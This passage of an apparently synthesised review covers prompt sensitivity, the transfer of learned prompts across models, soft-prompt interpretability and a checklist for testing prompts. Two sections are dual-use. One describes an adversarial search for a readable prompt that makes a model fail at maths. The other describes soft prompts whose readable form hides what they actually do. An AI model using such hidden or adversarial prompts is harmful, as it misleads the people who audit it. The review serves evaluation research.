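Part of that sensitivity may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt, which differed in wording and in details such as whether letters or numbers labelled the options. They scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options on multiple-choice questions, and looked for an answer in a fixed format on some other tasks. In the second method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each reply and judged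 whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts with the traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so the model had apparently been giving much the same answers whichever prompt was used. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) On maths problems, where the traditional scorer already recognised different ways of writing the same answer, both methods found little sensitivity to the prompt.

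A judge is also a model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how that prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this problem. To check their judge's verdicts, Hua and colleagues had people review 600 answers for each of six datasets, and the people largely agreed with the judge.

Their human check also shows that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same with all 12 prompts. For the other 27%, at least one prompt changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and this happened for 48% of the hardest science questions. Hua and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that wording hardly matters. That is reasonable for average scores, but someone who relies on individual answers may disagree.

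*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) supports the more cautious reading. It reports substantial inconsistency even among paraphrases that had passed a strict check for equal meaning. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies:

- In *KairosAgent* (2026), a forecasting system's accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points when the researchers reworded its rules for using tools.
- In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), labelling the options with Roman numerals lowered performance by 30.44% in one comparison, although the prompts explained the labels.

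Testing random rewordings also reveals little about the worst case. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for a readable prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. Their prompt still stated the task and the answer format, but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the answer placeholder from the format instruction instead of replacing it with a number. Few people would add such facts by accident, but anyone reading the prompt would expect them to be harmless.

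These experiments don't show whether readable *learned* prompts are less brittle than unreadable ones. Hua and colleagues tested ordinary templates, which nobody had optimised. The tests on AutoPrompt's strings involved deleting and shuffling tokens, because nobody can paraphrase a string like "concretepathic workplace". Someone using a readable learned prompt can at least reword it and check whether it still works.

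### Moving the prompt to another model

Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had learned on Qwen3-8B. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, about three-quarters as much as it rose with prompts learned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, and the score on one of the maths benchmarks rose by only 1.1 points.

Results since then have been less consistent. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, the prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of seven other models play worse. The Flash Lite prompts consisted mostly of worked examples, which may have suited that model more than others. A prompt learned on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. A prompt's gain on the model it was learned on is therefore a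 poor guide to how well it will transfer.

Other studies also found large differences:

- In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts learned on Qwen3.5-9B for untangling overlapping conversations did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts down to the minimum that still worked on one model. The versions made for gemma-2-9b-it scored an average of 96.7% on five other models, while a version made for Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none of them.

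A small change in the average can again hide larger changes in individual answers. In the transfer tests in *Surrogate Fidelity*, accuracy fell only slightly, but almost one in ten of the receiving model's predictions differed from those it made with its usual prompt.

A prompt's owner may have to change models. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, states that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. The replacement may be better overall but respond differently to an old prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes how a company moved its search product to newer models, quotes OpenAI's warning that prompts optimised for other models "may not immediately work" with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules, so a flawed instruction that an older model ignored could start to cause problems.

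*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models using the same prompt. The models had to judge how relevant a document is to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of the older version's correct judgements wrong. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the figure was 6.7%. A different prompt for the same task made the newer versions lose many more correct judgements in nearly all the model families, so the size of this loss depends partly on the prompt.

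*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several possible warning signs that an update will break a particular answer, such as how much the probability of the old answer had shifted. It found none that works in general, so the owner has to run the tests again after an update.

### Does reading a prompt tell you what it does?

A soft prompt consists of vectors, which have to be turned into words before anyone can read them. The usual method replaces each vector with the nearest token. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the resulting text can be unrelated to the task the prompt performs.

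They trained soft prompts on GPT-2 with a loss made of two parts:

loss = task loss + γ × distance from a chosen text

The first part rewards the prompt for classifying reviews, news or questions correctly. The second keeps its vectors close to those of a chosen text unrelated to the task. The researchers used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. With γ at 0.01, the nearest tokens generally spelled out the chosen text almost word for word, and accuracy was only about 1.4% lower on average than without the second part. With one of these soft prompts, the model sorted film reviews into five grades about as well as with an unrestricted one, even though the prompt's nearest tokens spelled out a line of code for keeping a number within limits.

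This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest token. Khashabi and colleagues measured nearness by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results, with the highest total counting as nearest. In a vocabulary of two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors (0.4, 0.7), (0.1, 5) and (−3, 0.2) all turn into the second token, though the model receives very different numbers for each. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, which gives training many ways to solve the task without changing the nearest token.

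Accuracy fell by about 1.6% even when the chosen text correctly described the task. The fall tended to be smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could give a harmless description of a soft prompt that in fact discriminates against some job applicants.

Asking a model to describe its soft prompt works better than looking up the nearest tokens, but the description still loses information. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) transferred soft prompts to another version of a model that finds objects in images, using either the original vectors or the written description. The vectors beat the description on 18 of 20 datasets, by 2.3 points on average. So a soft prompt can keep some of its effect on a related model, including some that the description misses.

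Hard prompts avoid this problem because the model receives exactly the tokens that people read, but they may not work for the reasons their words suggest. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, and some inserted an irrelevant remark between the two sentences.

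In most of their tests, they gave the models up to 256 labelled examples along with a template. Models learned as quickly with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. But labelled examples can teach the task whatever the template says, so the results without any examples are more telling. T0++, a 2021 model trained to follow written instructions, produced these:

| Text placed between the two sentences | Accuracy (%) |
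|---|---|
| Are we justified in saying that | 78 |
| Is that grammatically correct? | 78 |
| A remark about inflections in Middle English | 72 |

All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged their grammar would have scored 52.7%. T0++ seems to have guessed the task from the pair of sentences and the choice between "yes" and "no". The meaning of the instructions still mattered, since proper instructions did significantly better on average than each of the other kinds. Other models were also very sensitive to the answer words. When "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, the median accuracy of a small model, ALBERT, was 22 points lower after 32 examples.

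Newer models follow instructions far better, but a prompt's apparent meaning can still be a poor guide to its effect. Besides finding irrelevant prompts that raised scores, Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts that would make models choose the first option in a multiple-choice question. Prompts about being first, which never mentioned the options, worked better than the command "Always pick the first answer". They also found unrelated prompts that pushed models toward even or prime numbers, usually more strongly than a direct request did.

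Unlike in Webson and Pavlick's experiment, the irrelevant prompts here still told the model to answer the user's question, and the question itself made the task clear. These prompts may also have raised scores just by making replies shorter or better formatted. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of the MATH-500 problems in the test when asked to reason step by step, and 46% with an irrelevant prompt. Giummarra and colleagues got 82.8% from the later Qwen3.8-27B with a one-line prompt. The settings differed, but the gap is so large that many of the older model's answers may have been cut off or in the wrong format.

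Sensible instructions can also cause problems that the score doesn't measure. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA and two other optimisers on a system that had to answer in a fixed format with citations, but was scored only on whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA, correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points. The learned prompts led the model to reason before answering, and the system cut off every reply after 200 tokens, so many replies ended before the answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens almost eliminated the problem. Nobody could have predicted the problem from the prompt alone, because it also depended on the token limit, which was set elsewhere in the system.

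*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that adding even phrases such as "make sure to" was associated with lower scores on maths tasks, though mostly on one dataset. People can spot some bad instructions by reading them, but they have to test an instruction to know that it works. A detector that recognises unreadable prompts from a model's activations probably wouldn't help here, since all of these prompts are in ordinary English.

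### A test for a learned prompt

A short test can check a learned prompt before anyone relies on it, whether or not people can read it:

1. **Held-out data.** Score the prompt on examples that played no part in the search, including the choice of the final prompt. Have a person or a judge model read some of the replies marked wrong, in case the scorer rejected good answers. Check any requirements that the score leaves out, such as format or citations.
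2. **A written prompt as control.** Ask someone who knows the task to write a clear instruction, and run it on the same examples. Give it the same edits and the same change of model in the steps below.
3. **Single-token deletions.** Delete each token in turn. If removing a stray bracket does more damage than removing a key word, the prompt doesn't work the way it reads.
4. **Paraphrases.** Reword the prompt in ten or so ways and change its layout. Report the worst score as well as the average. An unreadable prompt can't take this step, which is a reason to prefer a readable one.
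5. **A second model.** Run the unchanged prompt on another model, ideally the likely replacement, and compare it with the written prompt there.

The first step matters because a search that tries many prompts will find some that do well by luck. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the gain to expect from luck alone:

expected gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of examples used to compare prompts, k is the number of prompts compared, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two prompts' scores on a single example. For GEPA on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, so the formula gives 3.8 points. The actual gain during the search was 1.3 points, and it became a loss of 0.8 points on held-out questions. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a milder version of this with their own optimiser, whose average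 gain fell from 7.9 points on the data used to choose prompts to 5.2 on new data.

The later steps require deciding whether a fall in accuracy is real. Suppose a prompt gets 90% of 500 examples right, and 84% after an edit. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 500) = 0.021

The fall of 0.06 is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about once in 200 tries. A fall from 90% to 88% would be only about one standard error, and reaching two would take about 2,000 examples.

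The runs aren't really independent, because both use the same examples. It is better to count the examples that changed. If an edit turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, the difference in standard errors is roughly

(newly wrong − newly right) / √(newly wrong + newly right)

The fall from 90% to 84% means 30 more errors. If 40 answers became wrong and 10 became right, the result is 30 / √50, or 4.2 standard errors. In Giummarra and colleagues' maths test, Qwen solved 22 problems with GEPA's prompt that it missed with the one-line prompt, and missed 3 that it solved with the one-line prompt. That gives 3.8 standard errors, compared with 2.5 if we treat the runs as independent. The counts are also worth reporting because Mitra and Mahmud saw as many as 17 results change when the net change was one answer.

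When many deletions are tested, some can appear harmful by chance. If 20 deletions make no real difference and we treat them as independent, the chance that at least one appears to lower accuracy by two or more standard errors is about 37%. The deletions that appear most harmful should therefore be tested again on fresh examples. For a 600-token prompt, testing the deletion of each token on 500 examples would take 300,000 runs, so it makes sense to delete whole sentences first and then test single tokens only in the sentences whose deletion affects accuracy.
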